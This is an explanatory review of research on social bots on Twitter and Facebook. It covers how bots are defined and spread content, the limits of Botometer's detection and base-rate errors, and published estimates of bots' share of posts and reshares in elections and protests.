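# Social bots on Twitter and Facebook: their share of what spreads and how they reach people

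## What social bots are and how posts travel on the two platforms

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or mostly by software that presents itself as a person. It has a name, a photograph and perhaps a line of biography, and posts, follows, replies and shares other accounts' posts much as people do. Twitter (X since 2023) and Facebook have both had such accounts for well over a decade. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) trace their spread on Twitter to the company's policy of encouraging developers to automate accounts through its open application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs read from and write to the platform. One of the first political uses of social bots came in 2010, when a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate in a Massachusetts special election.

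Running a bot takes little skill. Ferrara (2017), in *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion*, reviewed ready-made Twitter bot tools and found that they could search for a keyword and retweet the results, reply to any tweet that meets some criterion, follow everyone who uses a certain hashtag, and follow back anyone who follows the bot. None of these tasks requires the software to understand the posts.

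### Which accounts count

*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines a social bot as a program that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Many later papers start from this definition, which combines automation with imitation. But the same article counts simple news feeds as harmless social bots, although they don't imitate anyone and so don't fit the definition.

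Some researchers define social bots more narrowly. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, who ran bots on Facebook in an early experiment, distinguish social bots by their stealth, meaning that the accounts can pass for human, which a self-declared weather bot does not try to do. In *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers and sorted the bots in them by intent and by how closely they imitate people. They count only the close imitators as social bots, whether or not they do harm.

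*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) reviews 18 definitions from the academic literature and proposes a broader one based on automation alone, covering any automated account that handles content or forms and breaks ties. Ng and Carley argue that too many definitions assume malice, when the same technology serves good and bad ends. This is a fair reason to leave out intent but a weaker one for leaving out imitation of people, at least when studying how bots win friends and followers, because people who follow an automated weather feed know it isn't a person. The choice of definition also changes the counts. Ng and Carley's data include @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information under a name that identified it as a bot. It is a bot by their definition but not a social bot by the narrower one, so two studies of the same conversation can report different numbers of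 bots even if they agree on the facts about every account.

Spam bots overlap with social bots. Crude spam bots post near-identical messages, and Stieglitz and colleagues don't count them as social bots because any reader can see what they are. But a spammer can also make an account look like a real person's. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that such an account may differ from other social bots only in what its owner uses it for.

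Trolls and sockpuppets are fake identities that people operate by hand. The best-known operation, the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, reportedly employed hundreds of paid bloggers, and journalists routinely called their accounts "Russian bots". *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) excludes human spammers and trolls from the category of social bots, even when they are malicious, which is sensible because a person is still writing the posts.

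Partly automated accounts, or cyborgs, are harder to classify because nobody has defined how much automation turns a person into a cyborg or how much human attention turns a bot into one. *Social Bots* (2017) counts semi-automatic agents as social bots. The phrase "wholly or for the most part" is also imprecise, and some cases don't clearly fit it.

Some newspapers use a system that tweets every headline as it goes online, so software does nearly all the work of running the account. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether such accounts are bots or cyborgs, using the BBC's as their example. The degree of automation alone doesn't settle the question, but a newspaper's account is not a social bot, because it presents itself as a newspaper rather than imitating a person. A classifier that relies on posting rhythm may still flag it as one.

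An activist who writes twenty posts on Sunday and has a scheduling tool release them through the week is also not a bot, because a person wrote every word and the software only set the timing. Some accounts from the 2017 British general election are harder to classify. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that some people volunteered their real profiles for political automation, so software was posting under a real person's name and photo. Such an account fits the definition while software is posting from it, though to its owner's friends it would have looked like someone they knew.

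If a paid worker runs fifty accounts by hand, those accounts are sockpuppets, not bots. They can still produce the same fake engagement, which means likes, follows or reshares that inauthentic accounts use to make something look popular. Gorwa and Guilbeault add that hired clickworkers behave enough like ordinary users to evade bot detection. Even a perfect count of bots would therefore miss a good deal of fake activity.

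An account that posts text from a language model is not necessarily a social bot. Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, launched an account that uses a language model to comment on users' posts, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). The account is named CommentRobot, so it does not pose as a person and falls outside the definition. If the same model ran an account with a woman's name and holiday photographs, that account would be a clear example of a social bot. If a real woman asked the model for replies and posted them herself, the account would be human. The sentences could be identical in all three cases, so the text alone cannot show whether an account is a social bot. Even recognising machine-written text is now hard, according to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026).

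### Friendships and follows

On Facebook, one person sends a friend request and the other accepts it, creating a tie that runs both ways. On Twitter, a user can follow a public account without its owner's approval, and posts then flow from the followed account to the follower. Boshmaf and colleagues describe both networks as graphs, in which accounts are points and ties are lines. The lines are undirected on Facebook and directed on Twitter.

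On Facebook, a bot gains a friend only when somebody accepts its request. On Twitter, it can follow hundreds of strangers without asking, but it gains an audience only if they follow back, because following people brings their posts to the bot and not the reverse. Infiltration, a bot's success in getting people to accept its requests, follow it or respond to it, therefore depends on a human decision on both platforms, but that decision comes before any connection on Facebook and after the bot's own follow on Twitter. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues note that connecting with strangers is one of the main features of Twitter, so a follow there is weaker evidence of trust than a Facebook friendship, which at least nominally implies acquaintance.

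Ng and Carley distinguish these ties between users from ties that run through posts, such as retweets or mentions. The distinction is easy to miss in a diagram of a retweet network, where a line between two accounts means that one retweeted the other, even if neither follows the other.

### Retweets, replies, mentions and the ranked feed

A retweet shows someone else's post, still under its author's name, to the retweeter's followers. X now calls this a repost and Facebook calls it a share; "reshare" covers all three terms. Resharing is the main way a post reaches people who have no tie to its author.

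A reply appears below the post it answers. That post's author gets a notification, and other people see the reply if they open the conversation. For much of Twitter's history, a reply appeared in a follower's main feed only if the follower also followed the person being replied to. A mention is an account's name, preceded by @, inside a post. It notifies the named account, and the post goes to the writer's followers as usual. A bot with no followers can use replies and mentions to reach a chosen stranger, unless filters or muting block them. Hardly anyone else sees them unless that person responds.

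Which of these posts a user sees depends on ranking. Both platforms order posts with software that predicts what each user will react to, and they add posts from accounts the user never chose. Half or more of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user does not follow, and only 17% of time on Facebook goes to friends' content, according to figures cited by DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*. Ranking may therefore keep a bot with ten thousand followers out of most of their feeds, or show strangers a post from a bot with no followers. It also gives fake engagement a second purpose, since likes and reshares are among the signals ranking systems use.

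### What researchers could see

Suppose Ana posts something, Ben retweets it, and Chloe, who follows Ben but not Ana, retweets it from Ben's feed. The post goes from Ana to Ben to Chloe, but Twitter's data recorded two retweets of Ana. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) explains that the free API identified only the retweeter and the original author, so researchers had to infer the route between them. A network drawn from this data shows every post as a star with its author in the middle, as *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) illustrates.

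If Ben is a bot, Chloe saw the post only because a bot passed it on, but her retweet is recorded as one human resharing another's post. The record therefore doesn't show when a bot reached someone by passing on a human's post.

DeVerna and colleagues tried to measure how much the missing paths matter. For each reshare, they guessed which earlier account the person got the post from, giving better odds to accounts with more followers and to those that had shared it more recently. Because the right balance between the two is unknown, they tried nine settings and generated 100 versions of the network under each. They then ranked accounts by the reshares credited to them, a simple measure of centrality (how prominent an account is in a network), and compared this ranking with the one from the platform's own data. Agreement between the Twitter rankings was between 0.19 and 0.33, on a scale where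 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Only about a tenth of the accounts in either ranking's top 5% were in both.

These numbers show that a claim about who was influential on Twitter depends heavily on an assumption about the paths posts took, which many papers leave unstated. They do not show that the reconstructed ranking is right, because nobody outside the platforms has the true paths to check it against. An older approach used the follower graph and assumed that people reshare only from accounts they follow. Ranked feeds have made that assumption steadily less accurate.

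Facebook gave outsiders totals for how far a post had spread but no list of who passed it to whom. Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote in 2018 that researchers could not study bots there through the public API, so virtually all the work was on Twitter, apart from experiments in which researchers released their own bots. The literature as a whole is similarly weighted toward Twitter. The studies that did have detailed Facebook data came from the company or from collaborations with it. DeVerna and colleagues describe a collaboration with Meta, Facebook's owner, that rebuilt about a billion resharing trees from records of whose copy of a post each person clicked to share. These trees can still miss how a post reached someone, because a person may see it through one friend and share another's copy.

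Most of the free data then became unavailable. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter withdrew free API access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, a year later. X now charges for each item a program fetches and caps these pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month; anyone who needs more needs an Enterprise contract. The pay-per-use plans replaced flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). At 3 million posts a month, collecting the 20.7 million tweets in Ferrara's study of the 2016 US election would take about seven months, and collecting Ng and Carley's 5 billion would take nearly 140 years.

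Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers another route to data, at least in law, by obliging platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to grant them access. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls it helpful but not a perfect solution. In December 2025, the European Commission decided that X had not complied. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* puts the fine at €120 million and lists failings including restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a block on scraping (collecting data directly from web pages). Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X has six months, until January 2027, to give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding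 them by contract to scrape it. An outside audit will follow. The EU's advisory board thought the plan insufficient. The US government is joining Elon Musk's attempt to have the fine overturned, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Posts, reshares, exposure and effect

A hypothetical bot called Karen Holt has a stock photograph and a home town in Ohio. A script posts a sentence about a Senate candidate from the account every three minutes, day and night. The account has no followers and never replies to or mentions anyone, and no ranking system selects its posts.

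In a 30-day month, Karen makes 14,400 posts. If a researcher collects every post that names the candidate and gets 100,000, Karen made more than 14% of them. The first quantity, posts made, is the easiest to count, but it measures only how often the script posts.

Bots' share of reshares, where Karen scores zero, can be measured in two ways. Reshares made by bots are the fraction of all reshares that bots carry out, while reshares received by bots are the fraction in which a bot wrote the original post. If Karen's owner set the account to retweet the candidate all day, it would raise the first fraction but not the second. Only the second can show people resharing what bots write, and only after the researcher has removed the bots that reshare each other.

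Exposure means that a post appears in a person's feed, whether or not the person reacts. Karen's exposure is also zero. Outsiders cannot measure exposure for most real bots, because the platforms hold the records of what each feed displayed. Twitter dismissed outside research on bots, arguing that its API does not reflect what users see. Published view counts do not establish how many people saw a post either. Gorwa and Guilbeault recount that after the 2016 election, researchers used Facebook's advertising tools to conclude that people had seen posts from Russian-linked pages more than a hundred million times, and that critics replied that automated accounts might have generated some of those views.

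A bot's effect is whatever changes because of it, such as a belief, a vote or a decision to follow someone. Karen has no effect because nobody sees it, which is clear without an experiment. Measuring the effect of a bot that people do see requires working out what they would have thought or done without it, and counts of posts or views don't show that.

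## How accounts are identified as bots, and how errors change the results

Outsiders have to infer from an account's public behaviour whether software is posting, and every figure for bots' share of posts or reshares depends on how accurate those inferences are. Simple rules, such as counting anyone who tweets more than 50 times a day as automated, misclassify people who tweet a lot and miss bots that tweet less often. Inspecting accounts by hand is more reliable but impractical for millions of accounts. Most researchers have therefore used machine-learning tools, above all Botometer, which works only for Twitter. A group at Indiana University released it in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot, and by early 2022 it had handled over half a billion queries, according to *Botometer 101*, a tutorial by three of its developers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022).

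### How Botometer scores an account

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of Botometer. Given an account name, it fetched up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned the account, and turned them into 1,150 numerical features. Some features describe the profile, such as the age of the account or the number of digits in its name. Others describe the accounts it interacts with, the network formed by its retweets and mentions, the time between its tweets, its use of adjectives and other parts of speech, and the emotional tone of its posts.

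Botometer then combined the features with a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees built from example accounts already labeled "bot" or "human". Each tree used a series of yes-or-no questions about the features to classify an account, and the bot score was the fraction of trees that classified it as a bot. A score of 0.7 meant that 70 trees classified the account as a bot, not that it had a 70% chance of being one. The developers changed the website's scale to run from 0 to 5 because so many users read the score as a probability.

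The training labels are a weak point. The first training set had about 15,000 accounts that researchers had caught years earlier with honeypots (decoy accounts that attract spammers) and 16,000 human accounts. Those researchers called the accounts they caught "content polluters" and did not claim that they were automated. Varol and colleagues added 3,000 newer accounts, which they and four volunteers labelled by hand. The labellers saw examples of bots and humans but had no precise instructions, and when two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time.

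After this addition, the reported AUC was 0.94. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers used cross-validation, training on four fifths of the labelled accounts, testing on the remaining fifth and rotating, so the test accounts came from the same collections as the training accounts. When they trained Botometer on the honeypot accounts alone and tested it on the newer ones, the AUC was only 0.85. In *BotOrNot*, Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) had already warned that their original figure of 0.95 probably overstated performance because the training data were old.

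AUC measures only how well the scores rank accounts. To count bots, a researcher must also choose a cut-off and treat every account above it as a bot. The most common choice is 0.5, but published studies have used values from 0.43 to 0.8. A high AUC does not indicate how many people would be misclassified as bots at any of these cut-offs.

### From flagged accounts to a share of bots

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that at the chosen cut-off the classifier correctly labels 90% of the bots and 90% of the humans.

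| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Humans | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The measured share of bots is 14%, nearly three times the true share of 5%, and two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people. The classifier is no worse at recognising humans than bots, but it misclassifies more humans because there are 19 times as many of them.

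If the error rates are known, the measured share can be corrected. Sensitivity is the fraction of bots that the classifier flags, and specificity is the fraction of humans that it leaves alone. The flagged accounts are the bots it catches plus the humans it gets wrong:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

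In the example, the corrected share is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. This result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. Assuming 88% instead of 90% lowers the corrected share to 2.6%, and assuming 92% raises it to 7.3%.

Botometer's errors can substantially change estimates of how many accounts are bots. On their labelled accounts, Varol and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 85% at the best cut-off. A classifier with that specificity would flag 15% of accounts in a population with no bots, which equals the top of their widely quoted estimate that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts were bots. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because they drew the hand-labelled accounts evenly from the whole range of scores and so included more hard cases than a random sample would. But even after they reweighted the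 results to match the population, the honeypot-trained model classified only 86% of accounts correctly. Its errors were about as numerous as the bots, though missed bots and misclassified people partly cancel out in a total.

The correction works for bots' share of accounts but is not enough for their share of posts or reshares. Varol and colleagues found that the people Botometer misclassified as bots included unusually active users, who tended to retweet a lot. If each of the 450 bots in the table retweets 40 times and each of the 950 misclassified people retweets 20 times, people make more than half of the retweets that a study would attribute to bots. Correcting for this requires weighting the error rates by how much each account retweets.

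### What outside checks found

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer mostly on accounts that were almost certainly human or almost certainly bots. The human accounts belonged to members of the German parliament and the US Congress. The bots were mostly openly labelled ones from the Botwiki directory, plus 27 in German. They also included the accounts that Varol's team had labelled. They requested scores every day for three months in 2019, in English and German, and obtained usable data on 4,134 accounts.

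The AUC was 0.85 overall. It was 0.93 for separating members of Congress from bots but only about 0.76 for German politicians, even with the score that ignores language. When the accounts were resampled so that 15% were bots, a strict score cut-off of 0.76, taken from an earlier study, missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. In a sample of 100,000, that comes to roughly 3,000 bots and 2,100 people flagged, for a measured share of 5% when the true share is 15%. A strict cut-off can therefore give a count that is far too low even when two in five flagged accounts are people.

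Scores also changed during the three months, with 27% of the openly labelled bots above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others. Whether a study counted these accounts as bots therefore depended partly on when it ran. The test is limited because self-declared bots are not social bots in the narrower sense. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected bots that pose as people to be harder to detect, but they did not measure this.

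Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic use. Keller and Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign, but they did not share their list of accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same cut-off, and it flagged 51.8% of 521,991 followers. They examined every 2,500th flagged account by hand, 109 in total, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and many had been inactive for months or years. Six had at some point let a mobile game tweet for them.

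Gallwitz and Kreil took their other sample from a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues, who did share their list of accounts. Botometer had scored 5.1 million accounts, 197,971 of them above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil selected every 1,500th of these, 132 in all, of which 121 still existed. They judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician in California and a trauma surgeon. At least two were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, which contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation, among them a Dutch feed of research jobs and an account that retweeted a hashtag about green energy. None spread vaccine-critical messages, and Gallwitz and Kreil counted none as a social bot.

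Other teams have had similar results. Researchers studying tweets about mask-wearing labelled 500 random accounts by hand and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29. In an earlier opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, Gallwitz and Kreil report that they asked Keller for examples from the study of party followers and received four accounts, all belonging to German businesses.

This is strong evidence that most of the flagged accounts in these studies were human. It is weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that the best estimate of the number of social bots among the party followers is zero. The fivefold jump from 9.9% to 51.8% suggests that Botometer had changed, so the 109 accounts may have little in common with those that Keller and Klinger counted. In the vaccine sample, finding no social bots among 121 accounts is compatible with as much as 2.5% of the flagged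 accounts, or nearly 5,000, being social bots. Another 11 accounts had disappeared before anyone could check them, and a bot is more likely than a person to have been suspended. Gallwitz and Kreil also looked for malicious accounts that pass as people. One of their five automated accounts, @LoydGailpg, had six followers and shared links to travel articles, and it might qualify as a social bot under a definition that doesn't require malice.

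### The circularity objection and the developers' replies

Gallwitz and Kreil also object to the method in principle. The best possible classifier flags an account when

(share of bots) × (probability of these features in a bot) > (share of humans) × (probability of these features in a human)

The rarer bots are, the more bot-like an account should look before it is flagged. Researchers who choose a cut-off are therefore in effect assuming how common bots are, and their reasoning is circular if they then estimate that by counting the flagged accounts. Among the German followers, 67% were classified as bots with a cut-off of 0.5 and 52% with a cut-off of 0.76.

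The objection is correct for raw counts, but researchers can still estimate the share of bots with an imperfect classifier. Suppose a stricter cut-off in the 10,000-account example catches only 60% of the bots but leaves 98% of the humans unflagged. It flags 300 bots and 190 people, a measured share of 4.9%, and the correction again gives 5%. The choice of cut-off doesn't change the corrected estimate if the researcher knows its sensitivity and specificity. These have to be measured on hand-labelled accounts from the same population, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German results show that error rates from one group of users can be badly wrong for another.

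Since version 3, Botometer has offered its own adjustment, the complete automation probability, which combines the score with an assumed share of bots. For version 3 the developers assumed 15%, as they explain in *Social Bots*, a later handbook chapter. Varol's team had obtained that figure with an earlier version of Botometer, so this adjustment is circular as well. A score that corresponds to a 90% probability under the 15% assumption corresponds to only about 73% in a conversation where 5% of the accounts are bots.

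Botometer's developers, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, the paper that introduced version 4. They shared the concern about errors but argued that the reported false positive rate might be too high, because politicians' media teams use scheduling tools and their accounts may be partly automated. They added that the test left out suspended accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged at the 0.76 cut-off and found only one with any automation, whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Scheduling tools therefore explain very little of the false positive rate, but the objection about suspended accounts still applies.

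Yang and colleagues were sharper, accusing some unnamed critics of "cherry-picking and strawman" arguments for using small sets of accounts with many false positives to claim that no detection tool is valid or that social bots don't exist. This is a fair complaint about the lists of journalists or Nobel laureates that Gallwitz and Kreil had used in their opinion piece, but it doesn't apply to the vaccine sample, which appeared a few months later and took accounts at regular intervals from another team's list.

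In their practical advice, Yang and colleagues concede a good deal to the critics. They recommend that researchers who need a cut-off first label a batch of accounts from their own data by hand, check whether Botometer is useful there at all, and then choose the value that best suits their purpose. Researchers who can't do that should repeat the analysis with several cut-offs, because the choice can change the result. Yang and colleagues compared 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies with 2,000 about Apple's shares. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets at a cut-off of 0.5, but a smaller share at 0.7, because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6. Even when several cut-offs give the same result, it may be wrong. Gallwitz and Kreil found that a new account with a single tweet always got close to the maximum score, so it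 would count as a bot at almost any cut-off.

Yang and colleagues prefer comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups to using cut-offs. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this too, because the distributions differed between their samples even when each contained exactly 15% bots.

On balance, the critics are right about prevalence. A count of accounts above a Botometer cut-off is not a usable estimate of the number of bots unless somebody has checked a sample of accounts from the same conversation. Comparisons between groups are somewhat more reliable. If the error rates are the same in both groups, misclassification shrinks the difference between them but doesn't reverse it. The error rates differ when, for example, one side of a political argument has more people who retweet all day.

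False positives, however many, do not justify the opinion piece's claim that there is no evidence social bots exist. Boshmaf's team ran social bots on Facebook, and researchers have since found the fox8 network, a group of Twitter accounts posting text from a language model.

### Bots that go undetected

Botometer also misses bots, especially kinds that were not in its training data. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found that this happens because different features distinguish different types of bot. Varied use of adjectives was the best indicator of traditional spam bots, while fake followers were recognizable because they follow many more accounts than follow them. A classifier trained on one pattern gives low scores to bots with another. Version 4 therefore used a separate classifier for each type of bot and took its result from the most confident one.

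On six collections that the developers mostly kept out of the training data, average sensitivity rose from 42% to 84%. The share of flagged accounts that were bots rose from 52% to 64%, so more than a third were still human. When the developers pooled the collections, sensitivity rose less, from 77% to 86%, and the share of flagged accounts that were bots stayed at 70%. They report an AUC of 0.99 for the finished tool, which, like the earlier 0.94, comes from cross-validation on labelled accounts.

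Checking accounts by hand can also miss bots. The same paper cites earlier work in which human labellers, Twitter and detection software all failed to tell some newer spam bots from genuine users. An inspection like Gallwitz and Kreil's is good at clearing a paediatrician who posts under her own name, but it would also clear a bot that imitates people well enough.

Botometer's query logs show which accounts made ordinary users suspicious. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, removed bulk and automated requests from the logs for September 2020 to June 2023 and analysed the remaining 1.18 million or so checks of 834,749 accounts. The checked accounts were older than other active accounts (a median of 1,418 days against 728), had more followers (591 against 154), and were more often about politics, cryptocurrency or promotion. Names ending in a long string of digits,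 popularly seen as a sign of a bot, were only slightly more common among them (9.6% against 8.8%). Checks also followed news events. The account checked by the most people in a single day was Elon Musk's, which 217 people checked on 5 August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over the number of bots on the platform.

Of the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, 22.3% were under suspension by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The gap remained after Elmas adjusted for followers, bot score and political content. But platforms suspend accounts for many reasons besides automation, and an account that annoys many people probably also attracts more complaints. The logs therefore record whom people distrust, but are only weak evidence of which accounts were bots.

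The logs end in June 2023 because Twitter's new API restrictions shut down the live service. A revived version, Botometer X, has provided past scores since September 2024. Newer detectors target accounts whose posts are written by language models, and their published accuracy looks excellent. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile information, the sequence of an account's posts, retweets and replies, and two programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written. It correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in a collection built around the fox8 network and 97.50% in BotSim-24, a simulated social network. Some older methods did no better than guessing on the simulated accounts, including LMBot, whose accuracy fell from 90% on the fox8 collection to 49% on BotSim-24.

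These figures are probably a poor guide to how well the system would work on X today. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on accounts from the same collection each time, the practice that made Botometer's early results look better than they were. Recognising machine-written text also seems to have added little to the system's accuracy. With profile information alone, it was just as accurate on the fox8 collection and more accurate, at 99%, on the simulated one. The humans in the fox8 collection came from older datasets, mostly from 2017 to 2019, and the profile information included the date each account was created, so the system may partly have learned which dataset an account came from. Both collections also predate today's much more capable language models.

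The base-rate problem remains even if the results carry over. Half of the accounts in the fox8 collection were bots. If 5% of a population were bots, the same error rates would mean that about a quarter of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

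## What share of posts and reshares comes from bots

Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, studied Twitter's conversation about the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. They used seven hashtags, including #Catalonia and #votarem, to collect about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 accounts between 22 September and 3 October. They classified both the accounts that made retweets, replies and mentions and the accounts that received them, since either could be a bot.

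### Who interacts with whom

In their text, Stella and colleagues give only the share of interactions that went from bots to people, 19%. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups that mix people and machines, quote the full split:

| | Received by a human | Received by a bot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a human | 76% | 3% | 79% |
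| Made by a bot | 19% | 2% | 21% |
| Total | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Bots made 21% of the interactions (19% with people and 2% with other bots) but received only 5% (3% from people and 2% from other bots). People made the other 79%, and 3.8% of their interactions (3/79) went to bots. Because the published figures are whole percentages, this share could be anywhere from about 3.2% to 4.4%.

The split covers replies and mentions as well as retweets, so the 21% and the 5% are not exactly shares of reshares. Of the bots' interactions with people, 74% were retweets and 25% were mentions, leaving about 1% for replies. Bots retweeting people therefore made up 14% of all interactions (74% of 19%). Bots wrote 38.8% of all replies, but replies were a small part of the conversation. Bots produced 23.6% of all posts, including those not directed at anyone, and similar shares of retweets and mentions.

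Nearly one in three accounts in the conversation was a bot, according to Stella and colleagues. The bots posted less per account than people did, contrary to the usual picture of a script that runs day and night. People also interacted with bots far less than if they had picked accounts at random, in which case about a third of their interactions would have gone to bots. Some of these quiet "bots" were probably people, since the classifier mislabelled 12% of the humans in its tests. At that error rate, a measured share of one third corresponds to a true share of about a quarter.

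Bots were less common among the accounts with the strongest ties. Stella and colleagues extracted a core of about 12,000 accounts, linked when one had both retweeted another and replied to or mentioned it. Bots were 18% of the pro-independence group in this core and 12% of the opposing group. Humans scored 1.8 times as high as bots on PageRank, a centrality measure that gives an account more weight when prominent accounts interact with it. In a sample of 2,413 tweets that the researchers read, bots had mainly passed on news headlines from prominent accounts. The study's data record interactions, not what appeared in anyone's feed, so the 19% measures bots' activity rather than how much of it people saw, despite the word "exposure" in the article's title.

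The split comes from twelve days of conversation about one referendum, and the figures for other conversations look very different. Tsvetkova and colleagues nevertheless present the split as a description of Twitter's social bots in general.

Pastor-Galindo, Zago and colleagues (2020), in *Spotting political social bots in Twitter*, studied the Spanish general election of November 2019 using 5.8 million tweets from 783,000 accounts. They scored the accounts with Botometer, called the top 5% bots and the bottom 75% humans, and dropped the rest as unclear. Their figure of 5% for bots' share of accounts therefore follows from their definition and would have been the same if there had been no bots in the conversation.

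They report that a bot was on at least one side of 5% of the interactions, but of "an overwhelming 66.4%" once humans' retweets of other humans are excluded. Out of every 1,000 interactions, roughly 925 were people retweeting people, 25 were people replying to or quoting people, and 50 involved a bot. Removing the 925 leaves 75, and the same 50 bot interactions are two thirds of those. The 5% is more informative because the higher figure leaves out people's retweets of each other but keeps bots' retweets of people, so it compares nearly everything the bots did with a small part of what people did.

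A rough estimate from the article's other percentages is that, of the 50 interactions that involved a bot, about 34 went from bots to people, 15 went from people to bots, and at most one was between bots. As in Catalonia, bots made more interactions than they received, about 3.5% of the total compared with about 1.5%. Around 1.5% of human actions went to bots.

In *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres studied tweets about protests by Extinction Rebellion, a climate activist group, from 18 November to 10 December 2019. They counted an account as a bot only if Botometer gave it a complete automation probability of at least 0.65 and at least one of their own classifiers agreed. Even so, they classified 44,121 of the 93,499 accounts (47%) as bots, and 54% of the posts that people retweeted came from these accounts.

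Li and colleagues also published the split at other cut-offs, and it changes abruptly near the top of the range.

| Conversation | Human to human | Bot to human | Human to bot | Bot to bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan referendum, 2017 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| Spanish election, 2019 (reconstructed) | 95% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Climate protests, 2019, cut-off 0.65 | 30% | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| Climate protests, 2019, cut-off 0.75 | 41% | 9% | 26% | 24% |
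| Climate protests, 2019, cut-off 0.80 | 85% | 5% | 4% | 6% |

The climate rows are not fully comparable with the others, because Li and colleagues counted a bot's original tweets as bot-to-bot and a person's as human-to-human, which inflates both columns. That doesn't explain why the human-to-bot column falls from 26% to 4% when the cut-off rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Such a large drop suggests that a few heavily reshared accounts had scores in between. The tweets also came in bursts. During one four-hour burst, about climate protesters who had interrupted the Harvard–Yale football game, 87% of the tweets were people resharing accounts classified as bots. So whether people reshared bots a lot in this conversation probably depends on whether a handful of popular accounts were bots.

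### The 2016 US election

The best-known estimates of how much bots post come from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016). Bessi and Ferrara estimated that about 15% of the accounts discussing the election were bots, and that these accounts posted about 19% of the tweets. They used 23 search terms to collect 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts in three periods between 16 September and 21 October 2016.

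Twitter's query limits made it impossible to score every account, so the researchers scored the 50,000 most active ones. These were about 2% of the accounts but had posted 12.6 million tweets, about 60% of the total. BotOrNot, as Botometer was then called, classified 7,183 of them as bots, with scores clearly above 0.5, and 40,163 as human, and left 2,654 undecided. Bots were 15% of the accounts with a clear label, and their 2.33 million tweets were 18.5% of the 12.6 million. Applying these two shares to the whole conversation gives the published totals of about 400,000 bots and 3.8 million tweets.

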